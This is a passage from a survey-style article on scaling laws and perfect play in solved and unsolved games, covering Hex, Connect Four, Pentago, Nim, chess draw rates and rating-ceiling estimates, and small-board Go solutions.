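| 7×7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 11×11 (extrapolated) | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 13×13 (extrapolated) | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 19×19 (extrapolated) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |

The two fits differ by a factor of three on the largest board Jones tested and by a factor of more than seventy at 19×19. He showed that curves fitted only to small boards predict the larger ones well, and that the error shrinks quickly as the fit includes more boards, but he could check this only up to 9×9.

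Some of the paper's figures conflict. According to the text, the distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each step up in board size, but according to the fitted formula it grows by 270. The formula is probably right, since it gives a distance of 1,860 points on the 9×9 board, close to the 2,000 that Jones mentions elsewhere. The computation needed for any improvement over random play quadruples with each step according to the text, but only doubles according to the formula. Neither conflict affects the sevenfold increase in the computation needed for perfect play.

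Going from a 9×9 to a 10×10 board increases the training computation sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings, while a complete table doubles in size about thirty times, as in Go. A 7×7 Hex board has about 10²² positions, so Jones's programs learned to play it at MoHex's level with roughly one arithmetic operation for every 30 million positions.

### A race between computers and boards

Cheaper computation can close the gap to perfect play in Hex if the board stays the same size, but may not if the board grows. Each doubling of training computation adds 154 points on the rising part of the curve, so if the computation available doubled every two years, a program would gain 77 points a year. On a fixed 9×9 board, a program that has just begun to improve on random play would then need about 12 doublings, or 24 years, to become perfect, after which more computation would not improve its play.

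Now let the board grow as well. Each step in size costs 430 points, the equivalent of 2.8 doublings, or 5.6 years of progress.

| The board grows by one step every | Points lost per year | Points gained per year | Gap to perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 54 | 77 | shrinks by 23 points a year |
| 5.6 years | 77 | 77 | stays the same |
| 4 years | 108 | 77 | grows by 31 points a year |

In the last case the program falls further and further behind perfect play, even though its computation grows exponentially. Its lead over random play still grows, because the rating of random play drops faster, by 270 points per step or about 68 a year. With the second fit, the break-even point is one step every 6.5 years. If the side of the board grew by a fixed percentage each year, rather than by one row at a time, the program would eventually fall behind at whatever steady rate its computation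 doubled, because the number of doublings needed each year would keep rising.

By a similar calculation, a program with a hundred times as much training as a competitor on the same board leads by 1,020 points on the rising part of the curve, and the lead widens if its computation also grows faster. On a fixed board the slower program eventually reaches zero too, and the lead disappears. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result: when a measure of performance has an upper limit, even an exponentially growing difference in computation leaves no lasting gap. Win rates have such a limit, while playing strength may not if the optimal strategy is unknown. The paper classes playing strength in Hex, as a function of training, with the measures that keep growing, which fits the middle of Jones's curve but not its end.

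### Training or search

The ratings so far are for programs that search 64 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied this number from 1 to 512. Each network's rating rose with more search and then levelled off. For the same rating, ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search, until the search had shrunk to a single position. By this rule, the raw policy of a network with a hundred times as much training would match a program that examines 225 positions per move.

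Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation during training, and was surprised that the two were nearly interchangeable. He suggests that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices in all of them.

However, a programmer trains the network once, while the program searches at every move. Jones found that a network with two layers of 512 neurons was enough for perfect play at 9×9, and it takes about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position. A search of 64 positions therefore takes 32 million operations. Training ten times as long would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ more operations and reduce the search to around four positions, saving 30 million operations per move. If the network stayed the same size, the savings would equal the extra training after about five billion moves. For a program that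 makes fewer moves than that, searching more takes less computation overall.

The exchange works only where both curves are still rising, which may be why the weak version of Leela fell short even with 1,600 simulations. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents the exchange as a precedent for language models that give better answers when they compute for longer.

### Connect Four and Pentago

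Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the experiment with two other solved games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to get five in a line on a 6×6 board and end each turn by rotating one of its four quarters. A player may have as many as 288 moves to choose from, compared with at most seven in Connect Four.

They trained each size of network six times with different random seeds and rated 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. For Connect Four, they used a perfect solver as the reference. For Pentago, they used their best program with ten times its normal search and had it choose optimal opening moves from a four-terabyte table that Geoffrey Irving computed when he solved the game.

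Connect Four and Pentago showed the same pattern that Jones had found. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of computation until the programs reached the level of the reference player, then stopped rising. The slope was about 220 points per tenfold increase in computation for both games, despite their different numbers of moves. This was less than half the slope for Hex.

| | Elo points per tenfold computation | Expected score with twice the opponent's computation |
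|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% |
| Choosing the best of many random attempts | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | 510 | 71% |

The middle row comes from a toy model that Paul Christiano suggested to Jones. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that taking the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in the number of attempts, whatever the distribution of their quality.

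Jones noticed the resemblance because he rounded his own result to two thirds, but his slope of 500 points per tenfold increase implies about 70% for a doubling. With ten times the computation, the toy model predicts a score of 91%, while the Hex formula gives 95% and the slope for Connect Four only 78%. The resemblance to random attempts therefore seems to be a coincidence, not a general law of games.

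Neumann and Gros could not explain why the slopes differ. The cause may be the games themselves, or that Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks while they varied only the width. They warn that other training settings might also change the slopes, and they consider the straight line the more important finding. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the same kind of line to single-player tasks by treating two programs' scores on a task as the result of a game between them. However, its ratings start from random play, so they don't show how far a program is from optimal play.

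For a given amount of training computation, the strongest play also came from a network of a particular size, with training stopped long before the network stopped improving. That best size grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in computation. If the same rule held for chess and Go, DeepMind could have made AlphaZero stronger with the same training computation by using networks up to a hundred times larger. Neumann and Gros offer this only as a possibility, because those games and AlphaZero's type of network are very different from the ones they tested. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position. When they gave all their Connect Four programs the same computation per move, larger networks played better only up to a certain size.

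### Common positions first

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) try to explain why each equal gain in rating takes ten times as much computation as the last. They look at how often different positions occur. Under Zipf's law, the hundredth most common word in a long text occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one.

Branching alone produces a similar pattern in board games. Every game of Connect Four starts from the same empty board. If players moved at random, each of the seven positions after one ply would occur in one game out of seven, and each of the 49 sequences of two plies in one game out of 49. The frequency of a position is therefore roughly one divided by its rank. Neumann and Gros counted positions in the training games of their programs and found a close fit to this pattern in Connect Four and Pentago.

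One theory of language models assumes that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge in order of frequency and needs a fixed amount of capacity for each. Each new piece is then useful less often than the one before, so added capacity brings diminishing returns. The Connect Four programs behaved partly as the theory predicts. Their evaluations were most accurate for the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and take a solver far longer than the rare ones. Larger networks were more accurate on common and rare positions alike. Leela's mistakes in endgames with rare outcomes also fit this pattern.

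To test whether the frequencies affect the slope, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the programs chose their moves during rated games. This changed both the distribution of positions and the slope of the ratings, even at levels of randomness that barely weakened the programs' preference for optimal moves. But the two did not change in the simple proportion the theory predicts, and accuracy declined gradually with rank instead of dropping suddenly where the network's capacity ran out. Frequency seems to be part of the explanation, but Neumann and Gros say a full one is still missing.

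### Larger networks that play worse

In checkers and in Oware, a close relative of awari, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The programs had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs with other training settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros trace the problem to captures in these games, which gradually empty the board, so that many different games finish in the same few positions. These late positions become some of the most common in the training data. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and late positions are rare. The largest Oware networks evaluated late positions better than the smaller networks, but early positions worse. As the largest one trained, its errors on early positions fell and then rose.

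They suggest that the correct answer for a late position hardly changes during training, while the apparent value of an early position keeps shifting as the program improves. The network retains the stable answers and forgets some of the others. This is a poor trade-off because even a small search can handle most late positions, while mistakes in the opening can decide the game.

The evidence is weaker for checkers, where late positions take over more gradually, and leaving late turns out of the training data does not fix the problem in Oware. In 2022 the same researchers had instead suspected that the problem came from describing the board with whole numbers rather than zeros and ones. They had also seen a similar failure in a simple test game, which disappeared when a new network had to beat the old one before replacing it. The decline is therefore probably due to a fault in the training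 method, not a limit set by the game. Even so, extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given the wrong prediction.

### Level with a perfect opponent

"Perfect" has a weaker meaning in these experiments than in the solutions of checkers and Othello. Jones counted a program as perfect if it did as well as MoHex in a sample of games. The first player can always win at Hex, so a perfect program playing both colours against MoHex would win all 64 of its games as first player and lose the rest. But a program that lost one in a hundred of its games as first player would still be more likely than not to win all 64.

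Elo ratings also make strong programs look closer to perfect play than they are. Jones reports that his fastest program took just under three hours on one graphics card to become "almost equal to perfect play" on the 9×9 board, which he defines as a rating of −50. A program with that rating is expected to score 43% against a perfect opponent, where the best possible score is 50%. It loses about one in seven of the games that it should win as first player. The best Connect Four programs of Neumann and Gros came within ten Elo points of the solver, a gap that still amounts to about 1.4 game points in every hundred games.

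Neumann and Gros also compared their Connect Four networks with the solver on positions from random games. Even the largest network's raw policy remained far from the solver's choices, and the error in the networks' estimates of the result hardly depended on their size. The programs that equalled the solver in matches used a search with 300 simulations, and good play seldom leads to the kind of positions found in random games. The test accepted only the fastest wins and slowest losses as optimal, so it exaggerates the number of real mistakes.

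In a more recent test of the same general method, Kong and colleagues had their basic AlphaZero-style program play 60 games of Connect Four against itself, and every game contained at least one move that the solver rejected. On average, the first such move came within the first two plies. Their solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so it can reject a move that still wins, but a rejected first move is a real mistake because every opening outside the central column gives up the win.

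They also found a likely reason why such programs learn slowly. In 117 of 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage. AlphaZero's training treats the final result as the value of every position in the game, so it would have recorded all 117 as good for the player to move.

Boige and colleagues avoid this by training their simple program differently. It bases the value of each position on its current estimate for the best next position, and ignores who won the game. On mostly older graphics cards, it took about two hours to train for Connect Four, compared with two days for their AlphaZero-style program with 512 simulations, and the two programs made mistakes at a similar rate. When they used the simple program's evaluations in the AlphaZero-style program's search, that program's error rate fell too. The computation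 needed to approach perfect play thus depends on the training method as well as the game, and Jones's formula describes only one implementation from 2021. A better method could reduce the computation needed on every board without changing how steeply it rises with board size, but nobody has tested this by repeating the full series of Hex boards with the new method.

### A game where the curve breaks off

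Hex was a good choice for extrapolation because a program that improves slightly on a large board can build on that improvement. In Nim, *Impartial Games* found that AlphaZero-style programs became proficient only with fewer than ten heaps, although the exact winning method can be written in a few lines. More training of the same kind did not produce a rising curve like the one in Hex.

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, gives a theoretical reason. He studies shallow networks in which a small, fixed number of inputs is always enough to activate a neuron. Perfect play in Nim requires determining whether a large set of inputs contains an odd or even number of 1s, and such networks cannot do this. Adding neurons does not help unless the network also becomes deeper or its neurons less restricted.

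The task becomes much easier if the network is also given the previous position. If a player has just left the opponent a losing position, the opponent's move changes one heap, so the network only has to compare the two positions and cancel the change, without examining the whole board. Riis tested this with 20 heaps and a million training examples that contained the correct replies. A network given both positions learned to answer correctly, while one given only the current position mostly failed. The theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks, and the experiment doesn't show that a program could learn the method by playing against itself.

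The remedy does not work for every similar game either. When Kong and colleagues gave their Chomp program the three most recent positions, the share of its moves that agreed with the solver on a 9×10 board fell from 61% to 48%. A single bite in Chomp can shorten many rows at once, so comparing recent positions does not reveal a simple change to cancel.

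## Chess as a whole: ratings, search depth and draws

Nobody knows the result of chess with perfect play, although most experts expect a draw. Researchers therefore can't count mistakes in whole games as they can in Connect Four or in endgames with up to seven pieces. Instead, they look for signs that play is nearing a limit, such as smaller gains from extra search, more draws between strong programs, and player errors that shrink toward zero as ratings approach some level.

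### One ply deeper

In 1982 Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play against itself, with one side searching a ply deeper than the other. Between three and eight plies, each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, which corresponds to a score of about 80% for the deeper side, and the gain did not shrink as depth increased. In experiments with four other programs between 1990 and 1997, the average gains were about 195 to 232 points per ply, up to nine plies.

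In checkers and Othello, by contrast, each further ply of search improved play less than the one before. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that this is also true of chess, but that programs searching up to nine plies made so many errors that the effect was hidden. A long game full of errors gives the deeper searcher many chances to win, even if its advantage on each move shrinks as search depth increases.

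Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, argued that the older matches were too short to settle the question. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. By Heinz's method, a score of 80% in 20 games has a margin of error of 17.5 percentage points, so the true lead could be anywhere from 90 to 640 Elo points. Heinz instead played 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program.

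| Search depths (plies) | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

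The deeper version's lead halved between seven and twelve plies. Heinz was 95% confident that the decline was real, and a recalculation in *Self Play Statistical Significance* found stronger evidence than he had thought. Draws account for much of the decline, since they replaced many of the deeper version's wins while it lost about as often as before. They don't account for all of it, because the deeper version also won fewer games for every loss, falling from 5.6 at seven plies against six to three at twelve against eleven.

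A ply has since become a poor unit of measurement, because programs now skip most moves. At great depths, Stockfish 15.1 searches an average of only about 1.5 moves per ply. To reach a nominal depth of 49 plies, Stockfish 10 examined 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, estimated in the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* that an extra ply had come to add only about 50 rating points, but often less than doubled the search time.

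### What a doubling of time is worth

Weak programs also gain more than strong ones from each doubling of thinking time. TechMate, which ran on Atari home computers in 1988, gained 156 points per doubling, and Zugzwang gained 109 in 1994. According to the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the much stronger Komodo gained 107 points when its time rose from half a second to one second per move, but only 81 from two seconds to four. The Stockfish project's *Useful data* reports an older test in which increasing the time eightfold from one minute per game added 218 points, an average of 73 per doubling.

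A newer test in *Useful data* shows how much such figures depend on the openings. Stockfish 17 had one minute per game, plus 0.6 seconds per move, while Stockfish 14 had one to eight times as much time. The programs played each opening twice, with colours reversed. One set of openings was balanced, and the other gave one side a clear advantage. Each match had about 72,000 games. In the last two columns, a 2–0 result counts as two pairs.

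| Time for Stockfish 14 | Elo lead of Stockfish 17, unbalanced openings | Elo lead, balanced openings | Pairs won per pair lost, unbalanced | Pairs won per pair lost, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 164 | 72 | 162 | 112 |
| 4 minutes | 88 | 19 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| 6 minutes | 63 | 12 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 8 minutes | 46 | 7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Doubling Stockfish 14's time from four minutes to eight gained it about 42 Elo points with unbalanced openings but only 12 with balanced ones. The ratio of won to lost game pairs fell by a factor of about three with both sets. The extra time improved the older program's play about equally, but draws hid most of the improvement with balanced openings. A shrinking Elo gain therefore doesn't show by itself that a program is running out of room to improve.

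### Faster machines or better programs

Chess programs have improved through both better hardware and better software. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Michael Hippke later tested how well a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have played with the computing power of that time. His *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates its rating at about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the power of an ordinary 1997 personal computer. His *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that it would have matched Deep Blue on a 1994 machine with a 486 processor. He concluded that better algorithms had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more computation, or about ten years of hardware progress. This result does not apply to programs with large neural networks, which lose more strength on slow machines.

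The comparison between Stockfish 14 and 17 also isolates the effect of software, since both ran on the same kind of machine. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in ten-second games, and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. The versions appeared in 2021 and 2024. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware became only about 2.8 times faster in that period, so software contributed more.

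However, no single percentage describes the division between hardware and software. The newer software's advantage grew when both programs had more time, so faster hardware increased it. A fair split would also require testing an old program on a new machine, the reverse of Hippke's test. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a search of a major rating list that found no such case. Cheaper hardware also contributes to better software, because Stockfish's developers typically need tens of thousands of games to tell whether a proposed change helps.

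### Nearly every game a draw

Draws have become steadily more common among the strongest programs. In Heinz's experiment, their share reached 52%. *Truth from Zero* (2017) notes that Stockfish drew almost three quarters of its games against AlphaZero that year, although it ran with little memory and without its opening book. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, leading programs of similar strength now draw close to 100% of their games from balanced openings, especially with more time and powerful hardware.

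Organisers therefore use openings that leave one side with a clear advantage. Without them, a program can win far more games than it loses and still gain only a small rating lead. For example, if it wins 19 games of 100, loses two and draws 79, its score of 58.5% puts it only 60 Elo points ahead of its opponent.

Glickman's draw rate for top-level correspondence chess is similar, at about 95%. If the starting position is a draw, every decisive game contains at least one mistake. Drawn games may also contain mistakes that the opponent failed to exploit.

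In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, asked whether top players were drawing more often because they were within a few hundred rating points of perfection. He thought games between computers suggested not, since programs at that level still produced many decisive results. Today's programs draw so often that this objection no longer holds, but a high draw rate still may not mean that play is close to perfect.

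### Estimating the rating of a perfect player

Regan also developed the best-known method of estimating how a perfect player would be rated. A program evaluates every reasonable move in a large number of games, and the average error is how much value players lose per move, in pawns. In Regan (2012), *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, errors count for less when one side is far ahead. The average falls from 0.0883 for players rated 2200 to 0.0572 for those rated 2700, and a straight line through the data gives

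$$\text{rating} = 3571 - 15413 \times \text{average error}.$$

The line reaches a rating of 3571 at zero error. That is almost 900 points above the data, which cover a range of 500 points.

Regan tested the method again with 2.9 million positions and newer programs as judges. In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), he reports that a straight line fitted almost perfectly but reached zero error at a rating of no more than 3200. The two judging programs had ratings of about 3340 and 3350 on a leading list, above this estimate for perfect play. When he reduced the weight of errors in lopsided positions, the estimate rose to about 3400. Both lines fitted extremely well, so the quality of the fit could not establish which estimate was right.

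A reader pointed out a more basic problem. The method measures disagreement with the judging program, so a player who always chose that program's preferred move would be counted as making no errors, however many mistakes the program made. Regan accepted that his figure represents perfection as judged by the program, which he thought played at only about 3000 in these tests. In his later teaching notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he concludes that any estimate above 3100 from such data needs other supporting evidence.

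Extrapolating from how often players choose the program's top-ranked move gives a very different answer. In the forum discussion *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan reported that players rated above 2780 chose it 57.5% to 60% of the time, and that the share rose by a little under 1.5 percentage points per 100 Elo points. At that rate, it would reach 100% at a rating somewhere above 5000. But strong programs choose the same move as each other only about 75% to 80% of the time, a level the trend reaches at around 4000. According to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*, Regan later found that a straight line was no longer the best fit, which makes extrapolating this far even less reliable.

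Regan's third approach uses overall scores instead of judging individual moves. Suppose a program, with a little randomness in its choices, could score at least 25% against every possible opponent. By the Elo formula, no opponent could then be rated more than 191 points above it. Regan considers it plausible that the best programs meet this standard, which would put the rating limit in the 3800s. The randomness makes the program harder to exploit than a deterministic one. Matches against existing programs cannot show whether a program meets the standard, because it must also hold against opponents nobody has built.

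Others have estimated the rating limit by extrapolating the shrinking gains from doubled time until they reach zero. One forum participant used tests of Komodo to put the limit at 4400 to 4800 in *Estimated Elo Perfect Play* and at 3700 to 3800 in *Doubling of time control* (2016).

| Method | Estimated rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Average error, unscaled (2016) | at most 3200 |
| Average error, scaled (2012, 2016 and late 2024 data) | 3571, about 3400 and 3193 |
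| Complete agreement with a program's first choice | about 5000 or more |
| As much agreement as strong programs have with each other | about 4000 |
| Stockfish 17 scores at least 25% against anyone | 3800s |
| Gains from doubling time shrink to zero | 3700–3800 or 4400–4800 |

The estimates span almost 2,000 points, and the lowest are already below the ratings of existing programs. They can't all be measuring the same thing, and none is reliable enough to show how far Stockfish is from perfect play.

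### Why the ceiling moves with the opponents

Even an accurate estimate would apply only to one pool of players under one set of conditions. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, compares two lists that rate Stockfish 17.1 at about 3800 in blitz and 3600 in rapid chess. He argues that neither number is wrong, because the lists rate separate pools of players and fast games magnify the differences between programs. Adding Regan's 191 points would therefore give a limit of about 4000 on the blitz list and 3800 on the rapid list.

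The choice of opponents has a similar effect. Starting from balanced positions, a perfect player might draw nearly every game against another top program and gain only a few points, but it might often beat a somewhat weaker program. Connecting such results to human ratings is harder still. Regan supported his estimate of 3571 by noting that if a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against any opponent, nobody could be rated above 3600. But Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to rate the program on a human scale, because a human would have to keep playing it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

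Friedel (2026) predicts in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no program will pass 4000, because a sufficiently strong player can always steer the game to a draw. If chess is a draw with perfect play, this is a good argument that ratings have some limit within a given pool of opponents. It doesn't establish what that limit is, and Stockfish 15.1 had already passed 4000 on some rating lists by the time he wrote.

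### The drawing margin

A high draw rate would be natural if programs rarely made mistakes, but also if a player could make many inferior moves and still draw. This tolerance for inferior moves is called the drawing margin.

A simple model shows why the draw rate alone can't separate the two explanations. Suppose that inferior moves by both players shift the balance of a game by a normally distributed random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the game is a draw unless the shift exceeds a margin $m$ in either direction. If $\sigma$ is half of $m$, about 95% of games are draws. The draw rate depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma$, so small inaccuracies in a game with a narrow margin can produce the same rate as large inaccuracies in a game with a wide one.

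An inferior move doesn't count as a mistake if it keeps the draw. Much like the Chomp program, a chess program could therefore play perfectly from the usual starting position but make many mistakes in positions where the margin is thin.

Regan found an indirect sign of such a margin in human games. *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016) counts moves that lower a program's evaluation of the player's position by at least 1.5 pawns. Players rated 2600 or more made about six times as many of these moves when the evaluation put them slightly behind as when it put them slightly ahead. Regan suggests that many positions lead to a forced repetition of moves, which the program values at exactly zero. A player who errs when slightly ahead often lands in one of these draws, so the evaluation falls only a little, but a player who is already slightly behind has no such protection. He predicted that the effect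 would be absent from games that forbid repetition or are seldom drawn. Some readers proposed other causes, including deliberate risk-taking by the player who is behind.

Frequent draws between players do not necessarily mean that they play almost perfectly. Grandmasters rated around 2700 often draw with each other, yet the best programs beat them almost every time, as a participant points out in *The rating of a perfect player*. However, today's best programs draw with each other far more often than these grandmasters do, and when the openings are balanced, giving an older program more time now closes most of the gap to a newer one.

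Pairs of games from the same opening provide stronger evidence, because they can reveal mistakes even though chess is unsolved. If the opening is a win for White, a perfect player wins with White and at worst loses with Black, so it scores at least one point out of two. If the opening is a draw, a perfect player also scores at least one point. So whenever a pair isn't tied, the program with the lower score has made at least one mistake.

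When Stockfish 17 had one minute and Stockfish 14 had eight, the newer program scored less than one point in 2% of the pairs with balanced openings and 12% of those with unbalanced ones. These are minimum rates for pairs in which it made a mistake, since tied pairs can also contain mistakes. With the same program and the same amount of time, the detected rate was six times as high when the opening left a smaller margin for holding a draw.

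More thinking time should also have different effects under the two explanations. If programs are close to perfect everywhere, it should lead to fewer untied pairs from every kind of opening. If the margin is hiding their mistakes, untied pairs should become rare from balanced openings but stay common from unbalanced ones. The figures in *Useful data* allow a rough comparison of two matches in which Stockfish 17's lead with unbalanced openings was similar.

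| Time for Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 | Untied pairs, balanced openings | Untied pairs, unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds and 40 seconds | 23% | 54% |
| 1 minute and 8 minutes | 8% | 51% |

With six to twelve times as much computation, the share of untied pairs fell by two thirds for balanced openings but hardly changed for unbalanced ones. So at these speeds, a wide drawing margin explains much of the rise in draws. The comparison doesn't show what would happen with hours or days per move. Repeating it with much more time would help, provided the set of openings stayed the same, because organisers who kept choosing new ones could always find some that produce untied pairs between the current programs.

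Endgames give some support to the other explanation. Adding complete tables for up to six pieces gained versions 6 to 11 of Stockfish about 15 points but gained Stockfish 15 less than three, because the newer version already played these endings better. For positions with more pieces, a direct test would be to train an opponent specifically to beat a fixed version of Stockfish from the normal starting position. Repeated failure would not prove Stockfish perfect, but a reliable way to win would show a serious weakness that its draws against other programs had not revealed.

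## Go: small boards, handicap games and attacks on strong programs

Go is much further from being solved than chess, but it allows two measurements that are hard to make in chess. Handicap stones measure the difference between two players in points. Researchers have also trained programs solely to beat one Go program, and a similar test could reveal hidden weaknesses in Stockfish.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19×19, and Black starts. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A group must touch at least one empty point, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last such point. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones surround.

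### Counting the positions

Each of the 361 points on a 19×19 board is empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Most are illegal because some group has no adjacent empty point. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰, or 1.2% of the total.

Their program fills the board point by point and records only the border between the filled part and the rest: the colours there, which groups still need an empty point, and which stones are connected. Two partly filled boards with the same border can be completed in the same ways, so the program counts them together. A board 19 points high still has up to 363 billion kinds of border, and the 19×19 count was finished only in January 2016, almost ten years after the 17×17 count.

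Go has at least 10¹²⁰ times as many positions as chess. We can't tell from this count who wins with optimal play. Generalised Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve arbitrary positions on boards of every size.

### Why endgame tables don't work for Go

Chess endgame tables are possible because captures leave few pieces on the board. A Go board fills up during play, so a position with seven stones is usually from the opening, and a late position may have 200 or more. If the places of 200 stones are fixed, their colours can be arranged in 2²⁰⁰ ways, or about 10⁶⁰, although some of these arrangements are illegal.

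Othello boards fill up as Go boards do, but Takizawa could search the last 36 moves of Othello exactly because its discs never leave the board. Go stones can be captured and removed. Tromp and Farnebäck proved that, on any Go board of three or more points, captures let cooperating players get from any position with stones on it to any other such position, provided no rule against repetition stops them. In chess, a programmer can finish the table for five pieces before starting on six, because no move adds a piece. Go positions have no such order, so a table must cover practically the whole game at once.

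Lin (2018), in *Memory efficient algorithms and implementations for solving small-board-sized Go*, built complete tables of this kind for very small boards. The largest, 2×11, took 32.6 days. The 4×5 board took about 16 hours, and the 5×5 board has 225 times as many legal positions as 4×5.

### Boards with a proven value

Weak solutions, which can omit most positions, exist for somewhat larger boards. In 2003, van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk solved every square board up to 5×5 in *Solving Go on small boards*. On 5×5, Black can win all 25 points by starting in the centre.

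*Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, by van der Werf and Winands, reports that the 5×5 proof took 2.7 hours in 2003 and 14 minutes in 2009. The newer version of the program examined about 40% fewer positions, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the elevenfold speedup. Most of the rest probably came from faster hardware.

In the same paper, van der Werf and Winands gave the values of most rectangular boards with up to 30 points. Several of these values contradicted published human solutions.

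| Board | Black's winning margin | Earlier human analysis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 21 | 5 | proof |
| 4×6 | 8 | 1 | proof |
| 5×5 | 25 | | proof |
| 4×7 | 28, or 12 under superko | 4 | proof |
| 5×6 | 4 | 0 or 2 | proof |
| 6×6 | 4 | | belief |
| 7×7 | 9 | 9 | belief |
| 8×8 | 10 | | belief |
| 9×9 | 7 | | belief |

On the 3×7 board, the program also found the incorrect result, a win by five points, at a depth of 23 plies. The result didn't change until 39 plies, when the program found that Black can capture everything. An evaluation can therefore stay the same through many extra plies and still be badly wrong.

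### Rules against repetition

The entry for 4×7 has two values because Go rule sets treat repetition differently. Sometimes the players can take turns capturing a single stone, and without a rule this could go on forever. The basic ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. Positional superko, which Chinese rules prescribe, forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Van der Werf and Winands used a version of the basic rule with special provisions for longer cycles.

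Superko makes proofs much harder because whether a move is legal can depend on the entire game so far. As in checkers, a proof stored for a position may therefore fail when the game reaches that position by another route.

Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found a quick way to check whether a proof holds under this rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. Except in some special cases, which their program handles separately, it only has to check the winner's moves. If one of them breaks the rule, the program rejects the proof. The proof still holds when the rule forbids one of the loser's moves, because that only leaves the loser with fewer options. On the 3×7 board, this method reduced the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

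Kharma and Schintke's program solved 5×5 under superko in 16 minutes with six processor threads. The previous best program had needed more than five hours with six processes, though on a laptop. Kharma and Schintke also confirmed the value of 4 for 5×6 in about 19 hours on a machine with 192 threads. They were the first to determine the value of 3×10, where Black wins by 8. Van der Werf and Winands had proved only that Black wins by at least 6, and had found no upper limit after two months of computation.

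On the 4×7 board, superko changes the result. Kharma and Schintke replayed the line that van der Werf and Winands had published as optimal and found that White can do better at the 26th move. White makes a move after which Black can capture a threatened white group only by recreating an earlier board position. Under the older rules, a pass lifts the ban on doing so, so Black passes, recaptures and wins everything. Under superko, Black cannot recapture, and every other move endangers Black's own stones. Both players therefore pass, and the game ends with White's group still alive. A solution thus applies only to the exact rules used to compute it.

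The repetition rule can also matter more than board size. Lin's rules treat a repeated position as a draw, and Lin found a simple method of optimal play for single-row boards under them. Under superko, Kharma and Schintke took longer to solve the 1×18 board than the 5×6 board, despite its having only 18 points. Play on a single row consists largely of captures and recaptures, so the program can seldom reuse a proof.

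Their checks included about 78,000 comparisons with slower methods or direct tests of the program's rules, and none revealed an error. They also published the program and the commands for every run, which the earlier solvers' developers had not done. The proofs are not in a form that a separate program could verify.

### The next boards

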